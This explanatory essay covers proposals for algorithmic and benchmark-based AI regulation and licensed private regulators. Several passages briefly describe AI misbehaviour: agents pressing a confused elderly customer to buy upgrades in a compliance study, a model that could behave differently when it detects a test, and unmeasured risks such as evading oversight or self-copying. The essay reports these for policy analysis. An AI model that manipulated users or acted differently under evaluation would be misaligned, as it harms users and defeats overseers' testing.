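The tool can learn only from cases that someone confirms. If investigators examine only the accounts it flags, it will never learn about a method it has missed, so they also need to check a random sample of unflagged accounts. In Cuéllar and Huq's version, the regulator directs the tool's updates, so officials could require such checks.

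For vaccines, the legislature would set the goal and the algorithm would keep recalculating how to reach it. The goal has to be more precise than "reduce the epidemic". Suppose a dose for a 25-year-old bus driver prevents two infections and 0.001 deaths, while a dose for an 80-year-old prevents half an infection and 0.02 deaths. An algorithm that minimises infections would give the dose to the driver, and one that minimises deaths would give it to the 80-year-old. New data could change these estimates, but legislators would still have to choose between the two goals.

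The emissions algorithm would have more power because it would change the target itself. It would estimate how strongly factories and their customers respond to each change and use those estimates to set new limits. Factory owners could not learn next year's limit from the statute.

Refugee selection is the least promising of the four. People disagree about what makes a selection good, and the agency never observes how the families it turned away would have fared. Cuéllar and Huq themselves expect that engineers with little understanding of refugees' lives would design the tool.

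Cuéllar and Huq think rules that a model updates would particularly help legislatures, which can act only occasionally. A legislature could write the means of updating into the statute and leave less to an agency whose priorities may differ from its own. This would matter more if the US Supreme Court limited how much Congress may delegate to agencies. Cuéllar and Huq also worry that the standard could drift from what legislators intended.

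### Measure, compare, adjust

The emissions standard is a feedback loop. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) describes this kind of change as a shift "from statute to thermostat". A thermostat measures the temperature, adjusts the heating to bring it closer to the chosen setting, and measures again.

A city could control robots in the same way. Suppose it wants no more than 100 hours of pedestrian delay a week. Each week it would:

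1. measure the total delay;
2. compare the total with 100 hours;
3. raise the charge on operators if delay was above the target, or cut it if delay was below.

Suppose operators cause 300 − 10*p* hours of delay a week when the city charges them *p* dollars per hour, and none when the charge is above $30. The right charge is $20, but the city doesn't know this. It starts at $10, which produces 200 hours of delay. The city then has to choose how much to change the charge for each hour that delay is above or below the target. The table shows the charge over the first six weeks.

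| Change per hour of error | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $10 | $15 | $17.50 | $18.75 | $19.38 | $19.69 |
| 15 cents | $10 | $25 | $17.50 | $21.25 | $19.38 | $20.31 |
| 25 cents | $10 | $35 | $10 | $35 | $10 | $35 |
| 15 cents, operators react a week late | $10 | $25 | $40 | $32.50 | $17.50 | $2.50 |

At 5 cents, the city corrects half the error each week and approaches $20 smoothly. At 15 cents, it overshoots but eventually settles. At 25 cents, it overshoots so far that operators endlessly alternate between withdrawing every robot one week and sending them all back the next. The loop settles only if the change is below 20 cents.

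A delay in the response halves that limit to 10 cents. In the last row, the city raises the charge again in week 2 because operators have not yet reacted to the first increase. By the time they react, the charge is too high, and the swings never stop. Measuring more often would not help if operators still needed a week to move their robots.

To choose a safe adjustment, the city has to know how strongly and how quickly operators respond. A learning algorithm could estimate both from experience. But the estimates would go out of date when operators bought better software, and operators who understood the feedback loop could change their behaviour to influence it.

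Even a loop that settles can make planning difficult. A robot that delays pedestrians for two hours a week would cost its operator about $3,100 over three years at $10 an hour, and about $12,500 at $40. An operator that can't predict the charge may put off buying the quieter or narrower robot that the city wants it to buy.

Engineers have ordinary ways to keep a control system from switching too often. Many household thermostats let the temperature drift slightly before they switch, so the heating doesn't turn on and off every minute. A city could likewise ignore small errors, limit each change, and announce changes months ahead. Singapore has long used a similarly slow process for its road charges, in which officials review traffic speeds about every three months and adjust the charges in steps. All of these measures make the law slower to change, so it loses part of its advantage over an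 agency that amends its rules once a year.

Krier's own version relies on bargaining between personal AI agents rather than a government-chosen target. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by private agreement if bargaining cost nothing. Krier thinks AI agents could make bargaining nearly free. For example, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma would quote a high price for allowing diesel trucks on her street. A delivery company's agent would then either pay the residents or choose another route. Noise limits, kerb space and peak electricity rates would keep changing as new bids arrived.

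Krier concedes that constantly renegotiating property rights would destroy the incentive to invest. He would keep basic property rights and contract enforcement stable while leaving noise and parking open to negotiation. He also expects agents to settle on stable terms for most issues because renegotiating uses computing power. The computing power required is a weak safeguard, because his scheme relies on bargaining using very few resources. Explicit notice periods would be more reliable.

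The scheme also depends on conventional law. If truck operators start with a right to use the street, the parent has to pay them to stay away, and if residents start with a right to clean air, the operators have to pay the residents. Krier calls this initial assignment of rights a constitutional choice and leaves it to democratic politics. He also wants courts to enforce the bargains, and the state to prohibit risks such as engineered pandemics that no payment could make acceptable.

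### Tax schedules learned in simulation

A government could let an algorithm learn in a simulated economy first, rather than experimenting on real companies. The best-known attempt is *The AI Economist*, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in 2022. Simulated workers with different skill levels gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for money. A simulated planner set the tax rate for each income bracket and shared the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the planner both used reinforcement learning, so each adapted to the other's behavior.

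In very simple economies where theory gives the best tax schedule, the planner found that schedule. In more complex ones, an earlier version of the work reported that the planner scored 16% higher on equality multiplied by productivity than a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It did so even though the workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income.

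The advantage did not clearly carry over to people. When the same researchers tested the approach on participants recruited online, an AI-designed schedule scored about the same as Saez's formula on equality and productivity, but better on a measure that gave more weight to people with low incomes. The choice of score mattered as much as the learning. Multiplying equality by productivity means that an 11% rise in productivity makes up for a 10% fall in equality, a trade-off many voters would dispute.

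Later researchers changed both the objective and the simulated people. In 2022 Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained a system to redistribute money in an online investment game, using players' votes as the objective. A majority of players preferred its scheme to the alternatives. In 2025 *LLM Economist* replaced the simple workers with language models that played people drawn from census data. These are still simulations and small games, and their most immediate use in regulation would be modest. For example, a city could test how far the robot charge can move each week before trying it on real operators. The test would be useful only if the simulated operators responded roughly as real ones do.

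### Shared aims and local rules

A feedback loop changes the law over time, but a legislature's aims may also require different rules in different places. A proposal called "live governance" would use AI to adapt the rules to each place. Its premise is that central governments erase local knowledge to apply one rule everywhere. In the nineteenth century, for example, German states replaced old forests with uniform plantations that were easy to count and tax. Timber yields rose at first, but the forests later sickened.

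Under live governance, the legislature would fix the shared aim and the limits on local variation. AI would then help each community work out what the aim requires locally. In one illustration, AI assistants notice that many residents get hay fever from the trees in one park. The assistants put these residents in touch, estimate the costs and benefits of replanting, and help draft a proposal for the council. The council would still decide, so AI would have less power than in most of the schemes above. Residents would also have more influence than under microdirectives, which apply an objective that someone else has set.

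A national law might require that wheelchair users can always get past delivery robots. A town with narrow streets could then ban the robots during the morning rush, while a new suburb could require them to leave a gap of 1.5 metres. An operator in 300 towns would face 300 versions of the law. Its software could keep track of them, but a robot too wide for one town's pavements would still be unable to comply there.

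The proposal gives few details beyond such illustrations and does not specify who would check that a local version still served the national aim. A court could check after a complaint. The government could also run each town's rules through the same simulated streets and reject any version that left a wheelchair user stuck.

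## Benchmarks as legal requirements

Benchmarks are closer to current practice than the other forms of law discussed so far. A government that uses a benchmark doesn't have to put a number on each harm or train a model of good conduct. China already sets pass marks for chatbots. The European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks but doesn't set a minimum score.

### China's pass marks for chatbots

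Since 2023, China has required a security assessment of generative AI services that could shape public opinion. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, explained how to carry it out in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, 2024). SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, calls this document a clear standard for the assessment.

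TC260 lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of terrorism, sex discrimination and disclosure of trade secrets. A company writes its own questions to cover them and checks how its chatbot responds to a random sample.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
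| Questions to refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A chatbot that refused every question would never give an unsafe answer, but it would fail the last test, which consists of questions it is supposed to answer. These cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

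A single pass mark can still hide complete failure on one subject. Suppose a chatbot always fails on terrorism and is otherwise perfect. A bank of 2,000 test questions has to include only 50 on terrorism, so about 25 would appear in a sample of 1,000, and the chatbot would score 97.5%. A separate bank of 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse has to include only 20 on terrorism, so about 12 would appear in a sample of 300, and the chatbot would refuse 96%. It would usually pass both tests.

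TC260 lets companies assess themselves if their legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance sign the report. A company that meets only some of the requirements says so in the report and explains how it will meet the rest. The document sets no penalty for a failed test, so the consequences depend on the officials who handle the company's filing.

The requirements became a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 90% pass mark in its main text but puts the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates in an appendix "for reference". Its GB/T designation marks it as recommended, although officials can use it when they process filings. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which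 translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks, and companies must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The maker of a tool that screens job applicants could therefore declare an accuracy of 71%, and nobody could tell from the Act whether that was enough. Part of the difficulty is that lawyers and engineers use words such as "robustness" differently. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the two vocabularies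 so that future benchmarks measure what the law means.

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act uses benchmarks to decide which models face extra duties. Under Article 51, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials may judge by "indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that line after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII. The annex, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, starts with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used, and lists benchmark results later without specifying a score.

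The Act's preamble is more demanding, as *Recital 111* (European Commission) states that the benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, describes one possible method, which applies principal components analysis to scores on a range of existing benchmarks. This finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures how the models differ, which is usually a measure of general ability. Officials could then set a threshold on that scale.

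The measure would predict capability better than harm. Two models with the same general ability could differ greatly in how readily they help someone attack a power grid. The Act deals with harm separately by requiring companies to evaluate models with systemic risk, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but it doesn't specify which results would be unacceptable.

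### Turning legal duties into tests

Researchers have tried to fill in what the Act leaves open. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, translated its principles into technical requirements, matched these with existing benchmarks, and tested 12 language models. They converted every result to a scale from 0 to 1. A few of the requirements show how uneven the translation is:

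| Duty | What the test measured | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI-generated text detectable | Whether the text carries a watermark that software can find | 0 for every model |
| Protect personal data | Whether the model reveals memorised personal details | 1 for every model |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Whether the model denies being human in 74 scenarios | 0.36 to 1 |
| Help users interpret the output | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy | 0.61 to 0.98 |
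| Avoid discrimination | Whether judgements and recommendations vary with traits such as sex | 0.37 to 0.63 |

A pass mark of 0.9 on each row would approve every model on privacy and ban every model for lacking a watermark. The models really do lack watermarks, but they pass on privacy mainly because the test is weak. Guldimann and colleagues couldn't see most of the training data, so they had to guess which personal details a model might have memorised. They had no adequate test for two other requirements, that a system's output can be explained and that it can be corrected.

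Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, but the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Guldimann and colleagues calculated them as simple averages because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. Equal weighting is still a value judgement, because it lets a good score on toxic language make up for a poor one on discrimination. Guldimann and colleagues don't say which totals would comply with the Act, because no official standard sets a threshold.

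Existing benchmarks may also miss the dangers a law is most meant to prevent. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks under the headings of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the duties for general-purpose models. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. All six benchmarks were collections of questions and answers, whereas testing whether a model can copy itself requires giving it a computer. A regulator therefore couldn't simply adopt the benchmarks that companies already advertise, but the result doesn't rule out better tests.

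A more direct method is to put an AI agent in a situation where its instructions conflict with the law. *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* (Aithos Foundation, 2026) does this for ten provisions of the AI Act and the EU's data protection law. In one scenario, an elderly woman is confused by routine notifications from a device, and the agent has instructions to sell upgrades to every customer. A second AI plays the customer and steers the conversation so that the agent can reach its goal only by breaking the provision. Three AI judges compare the transcript with the legal text, and their verdicts matched human reviewers' 96.7% of the time. In more than 3,000 runs, the 12 models' compliance rates ranged from 7% to 54%.

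These rates would be misleading as estimates of everyday lawbreaking. The AI playing the customer could read the agent's private reasoning and was designed to overcome its initial resistance, and Aithos accepts that the rates don't carry over to real use. Breaches are also hard to score as a pass or fail, because the Act bans exploiting a person's age only if this materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. All the models pressed the woman to upgrade, but one was selling a €13 extra, and a court might not consider that significant harm. A benchmark that counted this as a breach would make the law stricter than the version legislators passed.

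*EU-Agent-Bench* leaves less room for such disputes because it compares what the agent does with its tools, such as which personal records it opens, with a checklist that cites the relevant law for each item. Its developers published some of the tests and kept others private so that companies can't train models on the answers.

### What a pass mark proves

Suppose a chatbot gives 900 safe answers to 1,000 questions drawn at random from a very large bank. Its score is 90%, but another sample would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000, or about 0.95 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 1.9 points, so the chatbot's true rate on the whole bank is probably between 88.1% and 91.9%. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the margin is somewhat smaller because the sample covers half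 of them.

A chatbot can pass with a true rate below the pass mark. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, a regulator would have to require a score of about 91.6%. TC260 also doesn't limit how often a company may draw a new sample. A chatbot with a true rate of 88% has about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on one sample, but about a 25% chance of doing so at least once in ten samples.

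Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The regulator could catch the chatbot that always failed on terrorism by setting a separate pass mark for each of the 31 risks, but a score of 90% on 50 questions has a margin of about 8 points. To reduce the margin to 1.9 points for every risk, the company would need 31,000 questions in total.

Rare harms are even harder to test for. If a chatbot answered all 1,000 questions safely, the regulator could be 95% confident only that the chatbot's failure rate on such questions was below about 0.3%. A service that received a million similar questions a day could still give up to 3,000 unsafe answers daily.

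These margins apply only to questions like those in the bank. Test writers choose questions to provoke bad answers, so a chatbot that fails 10% of them will usually fail far less often with ordinary users. It may fail more often with users who try harder than the test writers did, or who phrase things differently. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) tested 18 models on altered versions of 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks. The tests changed the items' wording, tone or framing, challenged models to reconsider their answers, and placed the requests in simulated workplaces. Models scored 14 to 37 points lower when graded on their worst result for each item than when graded on their average across these versions.

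Some of that fall would occur even if no version were harder than another. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of five versions would pass all five only 59% of the time, a fall of 31 points. Some of the rewritten items may also have tested something different, since a human checker found that only 83% of a sample preserved the original harm. Still, a person who wants dangerous instructions can ask five times, so the worst case is often the better measure for deliberate misuse, while the average suits accidental harm better. If a statute required "a score of 90%" without specifying the average or the worst case, the two readings would differ by much more than the sampling error.

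Emmerson and colleagues also let users of their dashboard choose how much a model's ability should count against it, since a capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. With *s* for the safety score, *c* for capability and *w* for the weight on capability, all but *w* on a scale of 0 to 100, the combined score is

*s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

A capable model with *s* = 80 and *c* = 70 would lead a weaker one with *s* = 60 and *c* = 30 by 80 to 60 if *w* were 0, but trail it by 49 to 65 if *w* were 0.5. A government that turned such an index into law would have to choose *w* and defend its choice. Many readers may not notice what a score leaves out. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 reported that they understood what the score meant, but only 10 reported understanding what it did not represent.

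### The comparison with crash tests

Governments license cars and medicines on the basis of tests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments can't yet license AI in the same way, because those tests rely on a theory of cause and effect to predict what will happen in untested situations, and there is no such theory for AI. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30. Similarly, pharmacology explains why a patient's weight affects the right dose, which helps researchers choose whom to include in a trial.

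Deep learning has no such theory, because training can settle on any pattern that fits the data. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a handful of requests, some for help with a bomb and others about tents or cakes. The toy refuses every dangerous request and accepts every safe one. But if all the dangerous requests contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do, the toy may have learned only to refuse requests containing that word. It would then answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". A larger benchmark would rule out this shortcut but might contain others that nobody has noticed. A toy could also behave differently if it detected that it was being tested.

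The contrast with cars is less sharp than Stanovsky and colleagues suggest. In the 1990s, airbags in American cars that met the official crash standard killed many children and small adults in low-speed crashes they would probably have survived otherwise. The physics was correct, but the tests used dummies the size of an average man. Regulators later added tests with smaller dummies. They found the flaw through records of who died on the road, which theory about force could not have replaced.

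Statistics can also partly replace a theory of cause and effect. If an agency tests the toy on a random sample of what children actually say to it, the failure rate will hold for the rest of those conversations, whatever the model has learned. The estimate stops being reliable once the company updates the model, children start using the toy differently, or someone tries to trick it. The objection is therefore strongest for new products and hostile users, and weaker for a system with a long record of doing the same job in stable conditions.

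Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval for high-risk uses of deep learning and, for low-risk uses, clear warnings about possible failures. The first requirement would rule out driverless cars, because nobody can approve each steering decision. Yet Waymo's injury record over 270 million driverless miles is good evidence of how its cars behave where they drive, even though nobody can fully explain their neural networks. Requiring a doctor's approval is much easier to defend for a medical system with no such record, if the doctor has enough time to question the system's output and disagree with it.

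### Checking scores against harm

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that better benchmarks alone will not solve the problem, because companies feed evaluation results back into training. It wants regulators to govern through learning and inquiry. For delivery robots, a licence could depend partly on inspectors following up surprising results, such as a robot that passed all 500 simulated streets but drew complaints outside one school. The inspectors would ask why the test had missed the problem and change the test. Regulators would then use benchmarks to find questions to investigate, but companies would lose some of the certainty of a fixed pass mark.

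In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed*, Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas (2026) argue that Washington should debate how to measure AI's harms instead of whether to slow AI down. They call for a standardised, independently verified system to track those harms. Company accounts work in a similar way, since companies follow common rules for calculating profit and an outside auditor checks the result.

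Regulators can compare operators' safety records only if the operators count injuries the same way and report how many trips they made. Suppose one robot operator reports 30 injuries in 10 million trips and another reports 10 in 1 million. Although the first has more injuries, its rate is lower, at 3 per million trips against 10. But if the first counts only broken bones and the second counts every bruise, the rates aren't comparable. An independent checker would also need access to hospital records and complaints, because otherwise an operator could leave out injuries without anyone else knowing.

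Regulators could also use verified records of harm to test the benchmarks. An agency could license 20 robots with different scores, follow them for a year, and see whether the high scorers injured fewer people. If they did, the agency would have good reason to keep the test. If the scores were unrelated to injuries, the test would deserve no legal force, however carefully it was designed. Stanovsky and colleagues find this link between test and use missing, and an agency could establish it by observation before anyone could explain it.

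The method works only when harms are frequent enough to count and mild enough to tolerate while the data are collected. It would work for minor pedestrian injuries and biased lending. It can't show whether a test of how much an AI model helps with making biological weapons predicts real attacks, because a government would not wait for enough attacks to find out. For such dangers, regulators will have to rely on tests whose validity they can't fully check, so they have reason to set the pass mark cautiously and add safeguards that don't depend on the score.

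### Who would revise the test

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which an AI has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results, which ARC Prize verified, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

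A law passed in April 2026 that placed extra duties on any model scoring above 50% would have seemed to set a distant threshold for exceptional systems. Within eight months a leading model had passed that score, and cheaper models would probably follow, so the law would soon cover much of the industry. The drafters would also have needed to specify the setup, because with a threshold of 80%, Astra would have been exempt on one setup and covered on the other.

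Safety tests become outdated in a different way. A limit on how often a chatbot may help someone build a bomb doesn't become wrong when chatbots get better at mathematics. But the test questions need frequent revision even if the pass mark stays the same, because models acquire new abilities that the old questions don't cover and published questions end up in training data.

Ordinary lawmaking would struggle to keep up. California's DMV took about a year to get its driverless-vehicle rules from proposal to approval, longer than AI systems took to go from finding ARC-AGI-3 nearly impossible to solving it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the thresholds for systemic risk and add benchmarks without a new statute, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments then have at least three months to object. That minimum is nearly as long as one of METR's doubling periods,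 and designing and validating a test takes additional time.

China avoids the delay by letting companies write their own test questions. TC260 recommends that they update the main question bank at least once a month, while the list of risks and the pass marks stay fixed. Monthly updates are fast enough, but two chatbots that both score 90% have answered different questions, and the company with the easier questions gains an advantage.

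A legislature could instead define the threshold relative to other models. The AI Act partly does this. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve, without an amendment. A relative threshold suits a law meant to cover only the most advanced models, but it works badly for a danger that doesn't depend on what other models can do. A model that can help design a pathogen remains just as dangerous after a better model is released, but it might fall below the threshold.

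A more workable law would specify the harm and the acceptable failure rate, and have an independent body write the questions. That body could keep the questions secret while they were in use and publish them once they had been replaced, so that outsiders could check whether past tests had been fair. Each benchmark could also expire after a year unless the body showed that the benchmark still predicted harm or still separated safe models from dangerous ones. If a benchmark expired, officials would have to judge each system individually until a new test was ready.

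The testing body would need skilled testers, a lot of computing power and access to models before release. It would also need enough independence to fail a large company's product. Few agencies have all of this today, which is one reason some writers propose licensing private firms to do the work.

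## Licensed private regulators working to government targets

A government that can't test AI systems itself could license private firms to do it. The most developed plan of this kind is *Regulatory Markets*, which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark published in 2023. Clark had co-founded Anthropic and Hadfield was advising OpenAI, and the plan would cover both companies.

### How the market would work

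Suppose a city wants delivery robots to injure no more than 3 people per million trips. Under Hadfield and Clark's design:

1. The city publishes the target.
2. Private regulators apply for licences, and each has to show that its methods would keep its clients within the target.
3. Every robot operator has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can then impose requirements and collect fines.
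4. The city tracks injuries among each regulator's clients, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients exceed the target.

Regulators choose their own methods. One might set speed limits and send inspectors, while another might collect the robots' sensor data and train a model to recognise the near-misses that tend to come before injuries. Hadfield and Clark imagine a similar regulator for self-driving cars, whose software would look for risky behaviour in the vehicles' data. The regulator could then demand a risk assessment from the company, or even modify the cars' algorithms directly.

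Operators could switch regulators, so regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on safety, because every licence requires the same result. In ordinary performance-based regulation, the regulated company has to work out how to meet the target. Hadfield and Clark give that job to an independent firm because they want an industry that profits from inventing better ways to regulate. They doubt that government engineers would have the incentive or support to do this, even if governments could recruit them.

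A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. In Hadfield and Clark's example, some regulators of facial recognition check the training data, others test samples of the results, and one convenes jury-like panels. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company picks a regulator licensed in the countries where it wants to sell. Poorer countries could rely on richer ones to supervise the regulators, but Hadfield and Clark concede that governments might then collectively spend too little on supervision.

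### Too little skill and too little public control

Hadfield and Clark argue that existing approaches have two deficits. The technical deficit is that legislators and agencies don't know enough to turn public demands into workable requirements. Legislators can easily require "human oversight" of AI, for example, but specifying who should oversee what, and when, is much harder. They also cite early evidence that people can be more inclined to trust a faulty recommendation when someone explains the model to them, so requiring explanations could backfire, even though it seems an obvious thing to do.

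The democratic deficit arises when governments leave the details to industry. Most of the experts who write standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) work for companies that will adopt those standards, and the public has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark accept this arrangement for screw threads, where little public interest is at stake. They object to it for an ISO report on bias in AI, which offers statistical measures for a question that courts decide by weighing evidence of discrimination.

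A government target addresses the democratic deficit only if it settles the disputed question, as a limit of 3 injuries per million trips does. Hadfield and Clark would also allow targets stated as principles, such as a "reasonably low incidence of accidents". Such a target is a standard in the legal sense and would leave much of the choice to the private regulator.

In her 2026 paper, Hadfield still supports the plan and says the technical deficit is deeper than a shortage of expert staff. The companies that build advanced models hold most of the knowledge about them, and no established science predicts how the models will behave. She concludes that regulation needs research and development on a scale that only private capital is likely to fund.

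Her closest existing example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American securities brokers. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it from the market, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve its rules. But FINRA has no competitors, and the Commission doesn't judge it by outcomes. Its history is evidence that a state can delegate enforcement and keep control of the rules, but it doesn't show whether competition between regulators would work.

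### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A government commission would license private bodies, and AI developers could choose to have one of them certify and audit their safety practices each year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort suits (civil claims such as negligence) over harm that users caused by misusing their models. If a criminal used a certified model to write software that wiped a hospital's records, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. The protection would lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a model that escaped during testing.

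Ball compares AI with the telephone network, whose owners aren't liable when a caller commits fraud. Courts usually ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and he argues that almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable. He fears that under ordinary liability, juries with no expertise would decide the first real safety standards for AI, and that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

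Under Ball's proposal, the private bodies would write the technical standards, and legislators could add numerical targets later, once they had data on real harms, whereas Hadfield and Clark start from an outcome. Until those targets were added, the scheme's own measures would not show whether certification was reducing harm. Certification would also remove the financial penalty that liability already places on harm. Ball replies that the scheme would have to compete with the existing system, because developers could stay out. But a developer deciding whether to join would compare its own costs under the two systems, without counting the hospital's.

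He also offers weaker versions. The protection could apply only to incidents below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage, or a court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

### What legislators have done with the idea

California's SB 813 was initially close to Ball's plan. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm from AI certified by private bodies, which the state's attorney general would choose. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a weaker draft, in which courts would only presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the bill stalled in committee in May 2025 and that its author revived it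 with major amendments in January 2026.

By June 2026 the bill offered developers no protection from lawsuits and would instead have created a seven-member commission to write AI safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could have the expertise to write them for every industry. Legislators then dropped the commission as well.

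The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency will develop procedures for suspending or removing verification organizations. Companies don't have to hire these organizations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited to a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't decide the case.

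A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association opposed them for adding California-only rules before national and international standards were settled.

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed a law in July requiring major developers of advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year. In Congress, two representatives released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act in June. Under the draft, a federal centre would license the auditors.

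| Scheme | Must companies use a private body? | What the private body checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | Requirements it designs to meet a government target |
| Ball | No, but certification limits lawsuits | Technical standards it writes itself |
| California's SB 813 | No | Risks, by methods it proposes to the state |
| Illinois law | Yes, every year for the largest developers | Compliance with the law, including the company's own safety plan |
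| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, twice a year for large developers | Compliance with the Act and the adequacy of the company's safeguards |

California has adopted a system for approving private bodies but does not require companies to buy their services. Illinois requires companies to buy audits but sets no target for harm, so an auditor could pass a company that faithfully followed a weak safety plan, provided the plan covered the topics the law lists. Neither state has therefore tested a regulatory market. The audits could still build up the profession that such a market would need, which business groups called "virtually non-existent", according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

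### When companies choose and pay their regulator

Before 2008, the banks that turned mortgages into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could hire another. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. A robot operator that could choose its regulator would have the same incentive to pick a lenient one, and lenient regulators would gain clients.

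Hadfield and Clark themselves cite the rating agencies as a warning, and blame weak oversight for their failures. By their account, the law deliberately shielded the agencies from liability for errors, and government did not formally supervise them. They also blame weak oversight for the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, where the aviation regulator relied on intermediaries but had far too little money to supervise them, as inspectors had repeatedly reported. Under their plan, a regulator that let its clients miss the target would lose its licence and therefore all its business. Hadfield argues that this threat probably makes private regulators no easier to capture than public ones, and perhaps harder.

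The threat of losing its licence deters a private regulator from leniency only if government is likely enough to notice. Suppose leniency would bring the regulator another $5 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it $40 million in future profits. Leniency then pays unless the chance of losing the licence exceeds 12.5% a year.

For the delivery robots, the city could easily exceed that figure. Suppose the regulator's clients make 10 million trips a year, injuring 30 people on average at the target rate and perhaps 45 under a lenient regulator. If the city revoked the licence whenever a year's injuries reached 42, it would catch a lenient regulator in about 70% of years and wrongly punish a careful one in about 2%. A lenient regulator would lose $28 million on average to gain $5 million.

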